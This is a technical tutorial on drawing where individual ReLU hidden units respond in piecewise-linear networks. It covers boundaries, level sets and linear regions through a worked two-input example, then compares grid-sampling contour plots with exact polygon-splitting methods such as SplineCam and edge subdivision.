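# Visualising the input regions where individual hidden units respond in piecewise-linear neural networks

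## What a hidden unit's response region is

An artificial neural network is a function built from many small functions called units, or neurons. It takes in numbers, such as the 784 pixel values of a small greyscale image, passes them through one or more layers of units, and outputs a prediction. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. In a very common design, a hidden unit outputs zero for some inputs and a positive number for the rest. The inputs that produce a positive output make up the unit's *response region*.

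If a network has two inputs, every possible input is a point in a plane, and we can colour in a unit's response region. With 784 inputs, the region is part of a 784-dimensional space, and we cannot draw all of it. The definitions are the same in both cases, and most of them are easiest to learn in the plane.

### From the inputs to the activation

A hidden unit works in two steps. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more constant, the bias. The result is the *pre-activation*, written z. For a unit that reads d inputs x₁, …, x_d with weights w₁, …, w_d and bias b,

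z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

or w·x + b for short. The unit then applies an *activation function* to z. The one that matters for these pictures is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, z): it passes a positive z unchanged and replaces a negative z with zero. What comes out is the unit's *activation*. A unit is "on" for an input if its activation is above zero, and otherwise "off" or "silent".

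Training sets the weights and biases, and these fixed numbers determine all of the geometry. The m units of the first hidden layer take the network's inputs directly, the units of the second hidden layer take the activations of the first, and so on up to an output layer, which usually computes a weighted sum with no ReLU after it. The activation of a unit deeper in the network therefore depends on x only through the layers before it. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) treat every hidden unit as a piecewise-linear map from the network's inputs to one number, and a picture of the unit shows this map.

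A hidden unit's response is worth plotting because of the ReLU. Robinson, Rasheed and San (2019), in *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks*, point out that without a nonlinear activation function the network would simplify to a single matrix multiplication. Every unit would then compute an affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant), and its graph over the plane would be a single flat sheet.

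### A first-layer unit responds on a half-space

For a first-layer unit whose weights are not all zero, the inputs where w·x + b = 0 form its *boundary*. This is a straight line with two inputs, a plane with three, and in general a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. The response region is the half-space on one side of the boundary. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the response region, while changing b shifts the boundary without rotating it.

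The line alone does not show which side the unit is active on, because flipping the signs of both w and b swaps the two sides without moving the line. A plot therefore needs to mark which side is which. Robinson and colleagues shade the inactive side of each line, while Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw an arrow towards the active side.

A *level set* is the set of all inputs that give a unit the same activation. For an activation c above zero, it is the hyperplane w·x + b = c, which is parallel to the boundary. Moving a distance t in the direction of w raises z by t‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. The level sets for activations 1, 2, 3 and so on are therefore 1/‖w‖ apart, which means they are closer together when the weights are larger.

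By the same algebra, an input lies at a distance |z|/‖w‖ from the boundary. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, use a general version that replaces w with the gradient of z. They take the smallest such value over all units as the distance from an input to the nearest boundary in the network.

The activation is exactly zero at every input on the silent side, however far the input is from the boundary, so its zero level set is the whole silent half-space, including the boundary. No other level set of the activation has an interior. The level sets of the pre-activation z continue across the silent side, still parallel and still 1/‖w‖ apart. Only a plot of z, not one of max(0, z), can therefore show how far a silent input is from switching the unit on.

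Neuroscientists have drawn such sets for real neurons for years and call them iso-response sets. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (2022) describes work by Horwitz and Hass, who mapped them for neurons in the primary visual cortex over a three-dimensional space of colours. Some of the surfaces were flat and others were ellipsoidal or cup-shaped, and Horwitz and Hass used the shapes to infer whether a neuron combined its inputs linearly. A first-layer ReLU unit always has flat surfaces.

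Multiplying a unit's weights and bias by 10, and dividing the next layer's weights on its activation by 10, leaves the function the network computes unchanged. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) lists this rescaling among the changes that can't be detected from the network's output. The unit's response region stays the same, but its level sets become ten times as dense. A unit's apparent steepness alone therefore doesn't show that it is important.

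### An example with two inputs

A small network is enough to show nearly all of this. It has two inputs, x and y, three units in its first hidden layer and one in its second:

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(y)
- h₃ = ReLU(1 − x − y)
- v = ReLU(2 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃)

To draw the first layer, rule three lines and mark the side on which each unit is on.

| Unit | Weights | Bias | Boundary | On where | Level spacing |
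|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (1, 0) | 0 | x = 0 | x > 0 | 1 |
| h₂ | (0, 1) | 0 | y = 0 | y > 0 | 1 |
| h₃ | (−1, −1) | 1 | x + y = 1 | x + y < 1 | 0.707 |

The level sets of h₁ are vertical lines at x = 1, 2, 3, and those of h₂ are horizontal lines. The level sets of h₃ are diagonal lines. Its activation is 1 on x + y = 0, 2 on x + y = −1, and continues to increase down and to the left. The weight vector of h₃ has length √2, so lines whose activations differ by 1 are 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 apart.

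The three boundaries cut the plane into seven pieces, one of which is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). No unit switches on or off within a piece. An input's *activation pattern* is the list of which units are on and which are off, written below as three digits, with 1 for on.

| Pattern (h₁h₂h₃) | Piece | A point in it |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | the triangle | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 110 | beyond the triangle's sloping side | (1, 1) |
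| 101 | below the triangle | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 011 | left of the triangle | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| 100 | wedge at the corner (1, 0) | (2, −0.5) |
| 010 | wedge at the corner (0, 1) | (−0.5, 2) |
| 001 | wedge at the corner (0, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

Three units could in principle give eight patterns. The only one that never occurs is 000, because if neither x nor y is above zero, then 1 − x − y is at least 1 and h₃ is on.

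A *linear region* is a connected set of inputs that share one activation pattern, so the network computes a single affine function on it. For the first layer alone, the seven pieces are the linear regions. A response region depends on one unit rather than all of them, and it usually contains several linear regions. The response region of h₁, for example, is the half-plane x > 0, which contains four of the seven pieces (111, 110, 101 and 100).

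Papers define "linear region" differently, so their counts may not be comparable. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in use that are not equivalent. Some depend on which units are active, others only on the function the network computes. For one small network in their paper, the six definitions give counts of 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7.

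Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call a set of inputs with the same activation pattern an activation region. They use "linear region" for the connected pieces left after removing every point where the gradient of the network's output jumps. Activation regions are always convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of their points stays inside, but linear regions need not be. When a whole layer is off, its output is zero whatever the earlier units do, and many activation regions merge into one linear region. This happens in the example network wherever v is off. A plot coloured by pattern can therefore show more pieces than one coloured by function, even when both are correct.

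### Why the boundary of a later unit bends

Consider any second-layer unit, with weights a₁, …, a_m on the first-layer activations and bias c. Its pre-activation is

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_m h_m + c.

Within any one piece cut by the first layer, each hᵢ is either zero throughout or equal to its pre-activation wᵢ·x + bᵢ throughout. So z is affine there, because it is a sum of affine functions, and unless z is constant, the inputs in that piece where z = 0 lie on a single hyperplane. Often there are no such inputs, and the boundary doesn't cross the piece. The same argument works for a third-layer unit inside the pieces cut by the first two layers, and so on for deeper layers.

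When the input crosses the boundary of a first-layer unit hᵢ from its silent side to its active side, the sum z gains the term aᵢhᵢ. Since hᵢ is zero on its boundary, z does not jump there, and the two pieces of the second-layer unit's boundary meet. But the gradient of z changes by aᵢwᵢ. The second-layer boundary is always perpendicular to that gradient, so it bends where it crosses hᵢ's boundary unless aᵢ is zero.

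In the example, the boundary of v passes through (1, 1), where h₁ and h₂ are on and h₃ is off. The pre-activation of v is 2 − x − y here, so the boundary follows the line x + y = 2 down and to the right until it reaches y = 0 at (2, 0). Below y = 0, h₂ is off and the pre-activation is 2 − x, so the boundary turns by 45 degrees and runs straight down along x = 2. The full boundary is a closed hexagon. Gaines and Bi show a network of the same layout, in which the boundary of the second-layer unit is also a closed ring of six segments, passing through six of the seven first-layer regions.

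The other level sets of v bend at the same three lines. Their spacing also changes at these lines, because it is now one divided by the length of the local gradient. On this stretch, the spacing is 0.707 above y = 0 and 1 below it.

Rolnick and Körding proved the general statement that a unit's boundary bends exactly where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer, except in a set of networks of measure zero (randomly drawn weights would fall in this set with probability zero). They assume that neighbouring pieces with different patterns never compute the same function, which rules out the merging described above. In plots of networks that meet this condition, where two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the deeper unit. If neither bends, the two units are in the same layer.

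### Where the terms come from

The idea of studying these pieces goes back to Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*. They counted pieces to find out whether deep networks are more flexible than shallow ones with the same number of units. They use "response region" to mean a linear region of the whole function, rather than the region where a single unit responds. By their definition, the function ReLU(x) has two response regions, one on each side of zero, but the unit h₁ responds on only one of them.

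The following year Montúfar and colleagues improved the counts, and *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) proved by induction on the layers that the pieces are convex polytopes (shapes with flat sides). Hanin and Rolnick's 2019 work on activation patterns uses the name "bent hyperplane" for the boundary of a unit in a later layer. The name is slightly imprecise because, as Gaines and Bi warn, a bent hyperplane can, unlike a true hyperplane, intersect itself or split into separate parts.

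*On Transversality of Bent Hyperplane Arrangements and the Topological Expressiveness* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) gives the formal account. A later unit's boundary is flat in the space of the activations it takes as input. For v, this boundary is the plane h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 2 in a three-dimensional space. The bent hyperplane is the preimage of that plane, meaning the set of all network inputs that the earlier layers map onto it, so all the bending comes from those layers.

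Grigsby and Lindsey also showed that the boundary is not always thin. Suppose the bias of v is 1 instead of 2. In the triangle, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ always equals 1 because the three weight vectors cancel, so the pre-activation is now zero on the entire triangle and negative everywhere else. The unit never comes on, and its "boundary" is a solid triangle. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, avoid such cases by excluding from the bent hyperplane any region where the pre-activation is constant. Grigsby and Lindsey proved that almost all networks are free of this problem, and even a tiny change to the bias removes it here. It is most likely to occur in demonstrations that use round numbers picked by hand.

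## Drawing response regions by sampling a grid

The simplest way to draw a unit's response region is to run the network on a grid of evenly spaced inputs and use plotting software to trace the boundary between inputs where the unit responds and inputs where it doesn't. This works for units in any layer, but beyond the first layer the drawing is usually approximate, whereas exact polygon methods compute the corners of the boundary directly.

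### The procedure

For a network with two inputs, the steps are:

1. Choose a window, meaning the rectangle of inputs to draw. For the example network of the previous section, the square from −3 to 3 on both axes works well.
2. Lay a grid over the window and run the network at every grid point. Store each unit's pre-activation z. A 201 by 201 grid has 40,401 points and yields one 201 by 201 array per unit.
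3. Draw the contour z = 0, which is the unit's boundary.
4. Shade the side where z is above zero, and say in the caption that shading means "on".
5. Add contours at a few positive levels to show how steeply the activation rises.
6. Plot the data points on top, so that a reader can see which parts of the region contain real inputs.

Both axes need the same scale. Otherwise, a unit's weight vector will not look perpendicular to its boundary, and equally steep units will look different depending on the direction of their weight vectors.

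For the second-layer unit v, these steps give a closed hexagon with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−1, 2), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (2, −1). Suitable positive contour levels are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A contour at 1 would fail because v equals 1 throughout the central triangle, so there is no line to trace.

If a unit is on everywhere in the window, or off everywhere, it has no contour there, and only the shading distinguishes the two cases.

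### Why the contour needs the pre-activation

Contouring a unit's activation at zero has the same problem as contouring v at level 1. The activation is zero everywhere on the unit's silent side, not just along a line, but plotting software will still draw a line.

ContourPy, for example, is a Python library that includes the contouring algorithms of the plotting library Matplotlib. According to its *Algorithm description*, ContourPy labels every grid point as above or below the contour level, and counts points exactly on the level as below. At level zero, silent points are therefore below and active points above. ContourPy then interpolates between a silent point and an active neighbour to find where the contour crosses. Since the silent value is exactly zero, the crossing lands on the silent grid point.

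ContourPy's *Limitations* gives the example of a grid cell with one corner at 0 and the other three at 1. The contour at level 0 is two identical points at the zero corner. Across a whole picture, the contour connects grid points where the unit is silent, so it can lie up to one grid spacing from the true boundary, and most slanted lines come out jagged. The documentation for *skimage.measure*, part of the Python image library scikit-image, warns against contouring a two-valued array at its low or high value for much the same reason.

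Contouring the activation at a small positive level ε is an imperfect fix because it shifts the drawn boundary. For a first-layer unit, the boundary moves by ε/‖w‖ into the response region. With ε = 0.01, the boundary of h₃ moves by only 0.007, but that of a unit whose weight vector has length 0.05 moves by 0.2, nearly seven grid cells.

Interpolation adds a separate error, because the activation is not linear along a grid edge that crosses the boundary. Suppose z rises from −0.02 to 0.01 along an edge of length 0.03. The true boundary is 0.02 from the silent end. The activations at the two ends are 0 and 0.01, so a contour at 0.005 lands 0.015 from the silent end, on the silent side of the boundary. Contouring z at zero places the line correctly.

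In Matplotlib's filled contours, the lowest band includes its lower limit, so shading the activation from 0 upwards also colours the silent side, where the activation is 0. Shading z from 0 upwards avoids this because z is negative on the silent side.

The level also has to be set explicitly in scikit-image, because its contour function defaults to the midpoint between the array's highest and lowest values. In the window from −3 to 3, the pre-activation of h₃ runs from −5 to 7, so the default level is 1 and the function would draw the line x + y = 0 instead of the boundary x + y = 1. The function also returns positions as (row, column), so plotting them as (x, y) without reordering swaps the axes.

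### How marching squares draws the line

Matplotlib, ContourPy and scikit-image all use a method called marching squares. It treats each small square between four neighbouring grid points as a cell and does the following:

1. Mark each corner as above or below the contour level.
2. Find the edges that join an "above" corner to a "below" corner. The contour crosses these edges.
3. Estimate each crossing by linear interpolation. If z is −0.02 at one end and 0.01 at the other, the crossing is two-thirds of the way along.
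4. Join the crossings with a straight segment.

For a first-layer unit, this method is exact apart from rounding, even on a coarse grid. The pre-activation is affine, so linear interpolation finds the true crossings, and the boundary between them is straight.

For later units, marching squares is guaranteed to be exact only in cells where no earlier unit switches. An illustration in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) marks the points where a later unit's pre-activation changes slope because an earlier unit switches. A slope change partway along a grid edge can make the interpolated crossing point inaccurate. The method also can't reproduce a corner inside a cell, because it draws the contour straight there.

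A 201 by 201 grid over the window has a spacing of 6/200 = 0.03. The lines x = 0 and y = 0 fall on grid lines, so the four corners of v's hexagon on those lines are drawn exactly. The corner at (2, −1) lies inside a cell, and the drawn contour misses it by about 0.011, a little over a third of the grid spacing. The same happens at (−1, 2). On a 200 by 200 grid, zero is not a grid value, and all six corners are slightly cut off.

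The contour is ambiguous when two diagonally opposite corners of a cell are above the level and the other two are below. It then crosses all four edges, and the crossings can be joined in two ways. ContourPy joins them based on an estimated value at the centre of the cell, while scikit-image connects the low corners by default, so the two libraries can draw the same cell differently. These "saddle" cells never occur when z is affine, because the two pairs of opposite corners then have equal sums. A saddle cell in a plot of a later unit therefore shows that an earlier unit switches inside it.

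ContourPy's *Quad as triangles* describes an option that splits each cell into four triangles, so that the contour can bend within the cell. By default, the value at the new central point is the mean of the values at the cell's four corners. This doesn't involve running the network again, so the option doesn't reliably recover a corner of the contour that the grid missed. A finer grid adds information because it runs the network at more points.

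### How fine the grid needs to be

Sampling a grid can miss a whole piece of a response region if the piece is narrow enough to fit between grid points. This is more serious than trimming a corner of the region, which is hard to notice and usually harmless.

Consider a second-layer unit with output

ReLU(0.01 − ReLU(x − 0.015) − ReLU(0.015 − x)).

The unit is active only for x between 0.005 and 0.025, a vertical strip 0.02 wide. The 201 by 201 grid has columns at x = 0 and x = 0.03 but none between them, so every sampled value of z is negative and the panel is blank.

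Replacing x − 0.015 with x − 0.1y, and 0.015 − x with 0.1y − x, tilts the strip slightly without changing its horizontal width. On the same grid, seven successive rows have a grid point inside the strip, and the next three have none. The contour breaks into dashes about 0.2 long with gaps of 0.1, so a single connected region looks like several separate ones.

| Grid | Spacing | Points | Upright strip | Leaning strip |
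|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 × 101 | 0.06 | 10,201 | missing | 11 dashes |
| 201 × 201 | 0.03 | 40,401 | missing | 21 dashes |
| 401 × 401 | 0.015 | 160,801 | one strip | one strip |
| 801 × 801 | 0.0075 | 641,601 | one strip | one strip |

To check whether separate islands are real, one can halve the grid spacing and count them again. The count should stay the same if they are real, but here it goes from 11 to 21 to 1. Each halving takes about four times as many runs of the network. Zooming in often takes fewer runs. For example, a grid of 201 by 201 points over a window 0.6 wide has a spacing of 0.003.

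However, two grids can agree because both miss the same region. Both of the coarser grids in the table miss the upright strip, so anyone who stopped at those grids would conclude that the unit never responds.

The scikit-image documentation suggests another check, which is to compute the Euler number (the number of separate objects minus the number of holes) with and without counting diagonal neighbours as connected. A large difference suggests that the resolution is too low. This catches regions whose sampled points touch only at their corners, but it would miss the leaning strip. Three empty rows separate the strip's dashes, so at 201 by 201 the Euler number is 21 in both cases.

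Trained networks can easily have regions too small for a grid spacing of 0.03. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) trained a classifier with a width of 64 and a depth of 5 on moons, a standard two-input toy dataset. They report 9,232 linear regions with a mean area of 0.00067. A 0.03 grid has one point for every 0.0009 of area, so at least a quarter of the regions would contain no point. Muthivhi and van Zyl describe recovering the regions by grouping grid points by activation pattern, and they write the result as an approximation.

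A single unit's response region usually covers many linear regions, so the grid is less likely to miss it than to miss one linear region. But when boundaries are this dense, units in earlier layers switch on or off inside many grid cells, and the contour drawn for a last-layer unit is approximate in those cells.

### Ways to display the result

The most widely seen pictures of this kind come from TensorFlow Playground, a website where visitors train a small network in the browser. Google's *About TensorFlow Playground* describes it as an open-source project that began at Google but is not an official Google product. In *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks*, Smilkov, Carter and colleagues (2017) describe a network diagram in which each unit's box contains a heat map of its response over a square centred at the origin. Moving the mouse over a unit enlarges its map, and the visitor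 can overlay the training and test data. The site, titled *Tinker With a Neural Network Right Here in Your Browser*, uses orange for negative values and blue for positive ones.

One panel per unit makes it easy to see which side each unit responds on, how strongly it responds, and whether several units respond in nearly the same way. Smilkov and colleagues point out that ReLU units look clearly different from units that use tanh, a smooth activation function that ranges from −1 to 1. The side where a ReLU unit outputs zero is one flat colour with no orange. A heat map of z with the zero contour drawn on top would show more detail on that side.

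The Playground also lets visitors feed in products such as x₁x₂ and x₁² as extra inputs. With these switched on, a first-layer unit's boundary can be curved in the picture, because it is straight only in the space of all the inputs.

Separate panels make it hard to see how the units fit together. In *GINN*, Darlow and Storkey (2018) drew all the boundaries in one picture. Their network had three hidden layers of 16 units and learned to predict whether a pixel of an image was black or white from its position. They coloured the boundaries blue, red and green by layer and showed the network's prediction in the background. The picture shows red lines bending where they meet blue ones. With up to 48 boundaries, it is hard to tell which line belongs to which unit. Two units with the same boundary also look like one, even if they respond on opposite sides of it.

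Some visualisations compromise between these two designs. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) uses one picture per layer, with the boundaries of earlier layers in grey, which keeps the bends readable with less clutter. Robinson and colleagues put coloured dots in each linear region to show which units are on, which works for three or four units but not for 48. An interactive page from Dartmouth lets the reader select one unit at a time, then draws its zero line dashed and shades one side. The units use tanh, so the output on the unshaded side approaches −1 rather than 0.

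The most useful picture for checking a claim about one unit is probably a large panel showing the unit's zero contour, shading and a few level sets over the earlier boundaries in grey. A heat map is better for a quick look at a whole layer. Comparing response strength across panels requires a shared colour scale.

### How the window changes the picture

Darlow and Storkey plot the unit square that contains every pixel position, so their pictures show no inputs outside the range of the training data. Most plots extend beyond that range. If the data lie between −1 and 1 on both axes and the plot runs from −3 to 3, eight-ninths of its area lies outside the range of the data.

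Those outer areas can dominate a heat map, because a first-layer unit's activation keeps growing with distance from its boundary. The activation of h₃ is at most 3 within the data's range, but it reaches 7 in the corner of the window. A colour scale that runs up to 7 leaves less than half its range for the area with data. It is better to set the colour scale and contour levels from the activations at the data points and let the colours saturate further out.

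A tight window has a different drawback: it can cut regions open. In a window from −1.5 to 1.5, the hexagon of v appears as two separate lines, and its response region runs off the top and right edges. The plot doesn't show that the lines join outside the window. The scikit-image function leaves a contour open where it meets the edge of the array, so an open line may be part of a cropped closed boundary or of one that goes on forever. I would therefore draw two plots, one with a small margin around the data and one several times wider, and outline the data's range in the wider one.

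## Computing the boundaries exactly

A grid can miss a thin piece of a response region because its points are fixed in advance. An exact method evaluates the network at the corners of its affine pieces, so it finds thin pieces too. It returns the boundary as a list of line segments with known endpoints, correct up to rounding error.

The method keeps a list of convex polygons that tile the window. On each polygon, every value computed so far is an affine function of the two inputs, and the list stores that function with the polygon's corners. The next unit's boundary therefore either crosses a polygon in one straight segment or misses it. In rare cases, the boundary only touches an edge or a corner, or it covers the whole polygon.

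### The algorithm

At the start there is one polygon, the window, and its stored map is the identity. Each layer then refines the list:

```
polygons = [ (corners of the window, A = identity, c = 0) ]

for each layer, with weights W and biases b:
    next = []
    for (P, A, c) in polygons:
        G = W·A                  # row i = gradient of unit i on P
        k = W·c + b
        pieces = [ (P, []) ]
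        for each unit i in the layer:
            updated = []
            for (Q, on) in pieces:
                z = [ G[i]·p + k[i]  for each corner p of Q ]
                if max(z) <= 0:
                    updated.append( (Q, on + [0]) )
                else if min(z) >= 0:
                    updated.append( (Q, on + [1]) )
                else:
                    Q_on, Q_off, segment = cut(Q, z)
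                    save segment as part of unit i's boundary
                    updated.append( (Q_on,  on + [1]) )
                    updated.append( (Q_off, on + [0]) )
            pieces = updated
        for (Q, on) in pieces:
            next.append( (Q, diag(on)·G, diag(on)·k) )
    polygons = next
```

The function `cut` walks around the polygon. Where neighbouring corners p and q have pre-activations s and t of opposite sign, it adds a new corner at

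p + s/(s − t) · (q − p).

Both halves include the new corner and any original corner where z is exactly zero. The saved segment joins the two points on the polygon's outline where z is zero.

The last inner loop applies the ReLU. Multiplying by diag(on) keeps the rows for the units that are on and zeroes the others, so the stored map now gives the layer's activations. This loop must run after the cuts for every unit in the layer are complete, because all units in a layer take their input from the previous layer.

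Checking the corners is enough because an affine function on a convex polygon takes its largest and smallest values at corners, so if z is positive anywhere in the polygon, it is positive at a corner. The vertical strip of width 0.02 that two of the grids missed completely is therefore no harder to find than a wide one. The first layer puts an edge along the middle of the strip, at x = 0.015, where z is 0.01, and z is negative at the window's left and right edges.

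To draw a single unit's response region, one can stop at its layer and skip the other units there, which do not affect its boundary. The region is the union of the polygons where the unit is active, and the saved segments join end to end to form its outline. Cutting at z = c instead of z = 0 gives the level set at an activation c above zero.

### The example network in full

This example uses the same square window from −3 to 3. The pre-activation of h₁ is x, which is −3 at the two left corners and 3 at the two right ones, so h₁ cuts the window in half along x = 0. Then h₂ cuts both halves along y = 0, which leaves four squares.

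The pre-activation of h₃ is 1 − x − y. At the corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 3) of the upper right square, it is 1, −2, −5 and −2. The sign changes on two edges, a third of the way from (0, 0) on each, so the cut runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and separates the central triangle from the rest of the square. Cuts also separate one corner from each of the upper left and lower right squares. In the lower left square, the four values are 1, 4, 7 and 4, so there is no cut. The three cuts divide the four squares into seven polygons.

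Each polygon now stores its own map. Below the triangle, where the pattern is 101, the first-layer activations are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 1 − x − y. The pre-activation of v there is

2 − x − 0 − (1 − x − y) = 1 + y,

so the boundary of v crosses this polygon along y = −1. The same substitution in the other six gives the table below, with the values of z listed in order around each polygon.

| Pattern | z of v | z at the corners | Boundary segment | Area where v is on |
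|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | none | 0.5 |
| 110 | 2 − x − y | 1, −1, −4, −1, 1 | (2, 0) to (0, 2) | 1.5 |
| 010 | 2 − y | 1, −1, −1 | (0, 2) to (−1, 2) | 0.5 |
| 011 | 1 + x | 1, 1, −1, −2, −2 | (−1, 2) to (−1, 0) | 1.5 |
| 001 | 1 + x + y | 1, −2, −5, −2 | (−1, 0) to (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| 101 | 1 + y | 1, 1, −1, −2, −2 | (0, −1) to (2, −1) | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2 − x | 1, −1, −1 | (2, −1) to (2, 0) | 0.5 |

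Each segment starts where the one above it ends, and the last returns to (2, 0), so the segments form the closed hexagon from the grid plots, now with exact corners. Each first-layer line passes through two corners: x = 0 through (0, 2) and (0, −1), y = 0 through (2, 0) and (−1, 0), and x + y = 1 through (−1, 2) and (2, −1). The areas in the last column add up to 6.5, the area of the hexagon.

Six of the seven polygons split in two and the triangle stays whole, so the list grows from 7 to 13. Gaines and Bi prove that, in general, a new unit adds as many regions as its boundary has flat pieces. This is a useful test for code, because the number of polygons must rise by exactly the number of segments saved.

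The first row of the table describes the plateau where no contour could be drawn, because the level set of v at 1 is the whole triangle, including its interior. The activation falls from there to zero at the hexagon. This plateau depends on three weight vectors cancelling exactly, which is unlikely after training. But a second-layer unit with a positive bias also has a plateau wherever the entire first layer is off, and that can easily happen in a trained network.

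### Other exact methods

The trading firm Jane Street published a visualiser that finds the same regions by trial. For each region left by the previous layer, it tries every subset of the layer's units, assuming those units are on and the rest off, and uses a solver to check whether any input satisfies all the resulting inequalities. The pictures show the network's output as brightness and its gradient as hue. The firm's *Seeing neural nets, piece by piece* credits the work to Ricson Cheng, a machine learning researcher there.

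With 8 units in the first layer, the trial method tests 2⁸ = 256 patterns. Only 37 of them occur in the plane, since the i-th line crosses at most i − 1 earlier lines and so adds at most i regions. Jane Street's plot shows 32 of the 37, and the rest lie outside its frame. In a window that contains every crossing, polygon splitting finds all 37 after examining 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 11 + 16 + 22 + 29 = 92 polygons. With 16 units there are 65,536 patterns but at most 137 regions in the plane. In the second layer, the trial method tests every pattern in each region it found in the first. Its advantage is simplicity, since the code is a few lines around a solver and needs neither corners nor a bounded window.

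The networks pictured in Jane Street's post use a leaky ReLU, according to a footnote, because small ReLU networks easily get stuck in training. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by 0.02 instead of replacing them with zero. The first-layer lines mean the same thing with either activation. But a leaky unit still passes a weak signal on its "off" side, so a second-layer boundary can cross a region where every first-layer unit is off. With true ReLUs, the second layer's pre-activations are constant in that region, so no boundary can cross it.

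*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known tool for networks with many inputs. It computes the regions inside a flat polygon that the user places in the input space. Within each existing region, it processes all the new layer's lines together: it finds every point where they cross each other or the region's edges, sorts the points along each line to form a graph, and identifies the new regions as the graph's smallest closed loops. The user supplies the polygon's corners, a matrix that relates its plane to the full input space, and a PyTorch network made of supported layers. The network can include convolutional layers and skip connections.

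The reported times depend heavily on the network. For one random layer of 1,000 units with 8,002 inputs, SplineCam found 132,569 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, finding about 1,000 regions took roughly seven minutes on a machine with eight large graphics processors. In tests on the smaller VGG11, time grew roughly in proportion to the polygon's area, so using a small polygon saves a lot of time. The VGG pictures show modified networks, because Humayun and colleagues replaced the max-pooling layers with average pooling or strided convolutions for simplicity. The method can handle max-pooling in principle.

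In the worked example, the corner (2, 0) appeared twice, in polygons 110 and 100. With d inputs, methods that treat regions one at a time repeat each new corner up to 2^(d−1) times. *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (Berzins, 2023) avoids this by storing only corners and edges. For each new unit, the method evaluates z at every corner, finds the edges whose two ends have opposite signs, places a new corner on each by interpolation, and joins new corners that lie on the same face. In the example, nine edges lie along the three first-layer lines. The sign of v changes on six of them, which gives the six corners of the hexagon directly.

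These steps suit a graphics processor. Berzins reports processing millions of corners and edges in seconds on a consumer card, and running on average 20 times as fast as SplineCam on two-input networks. The code needs a bounded window. It accepts more than two inputs, but Berzins considers it impractical above eight, even for small networks. Someone who wants only the final unit's boundary can discard, after each layer, every edge where each remaining unit has the same sign at both ends. In a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, this cut the final number of edges from 2,576 to 228.

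*Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (Masden, 2022) records how corners, edges and regions fit together by giving each a *sign sequence*. The sequence has one entry per unit: +1 where the pre-activation is positive, −1 where it is negative and 0 where it is zero. With two inputs, a corner normally has two zeros, an edge one and a region none. The corner (2, 0) has the sequence (+1, 0, −1, 0) for h₁, h₂, h₃ and v, with zeros for h₂ and v because it lies on their boundaries. Replacing each zero with +1 or −1 gives the sign sequences of the four regions that meet there.

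Masden proved that, for almost all networks, the sequences of the corners alone determine the whole arrangement. Two networks can have identical lists of on/off patterns but regions that border each other differently, so determining whether a response region is in one piece or has a hole also requires the edges and corners. Masden used the method to find the exact topology of decision boundaries in small networks with two to four inputs.

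| Method | What it tracks | Inputs | Reported speed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | On/off patterns | 2 in the published plots | 2^m tests per parent region for a layer of m units |
| Humayun and colleagues | Regions, as loops in a graph | Any number, but only on a flat 2D polygon | 132,569 regions in 134 s; about 1,000 in 7 min for VGG16 |
| Berzins | Corners and edges | Up to about 8 | Millions of corners and edges in seconds |
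| Masden | Corners and their signs | 2 to 4 in the experiments | Polynomial in the number of units, exponential in the number of inputs |

For a two-input network with a few dozen units per layer, the polygon-splitting loop is probably enough. The polygons have about four corners on average, both in theory and in SplineCam's measurements, so each test takes little computation. Edge subdivision is worth the extra work for animations or thousands of networks, and SplineCam is worth it for a plane through an image classifier's input space.

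### Why this stops working with many inputs

Exact computation is also possible with more than two inputs. With three, the polygons become polyhedra, which can be cut in the same way. But the number of regions grows rapidly with the number of inputs. Gaines and Bi trained networks with four hidden layers of 16 units and listed every region, finding an average of about 2,100 with two inputs, 55,000 with three, 620,000 with four and 5 million with five. For a network with 8 inputs and a single layer of 128 units, trained on California house prices, they stopped the search at 8 million regions.

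Exact computation is impractical for networks with hundreds of inputs, even when they have few hidden units. Berzins cites a count by Serra and colleagues that took tens of hours on a server for a network with 784 inputs and 22 hidden units. Berzins gives the number of regions as of order 10⁷, but 22 units have at most 2²² ≈ 4.2 million activation patterns, so the true count can't have been higher than that.

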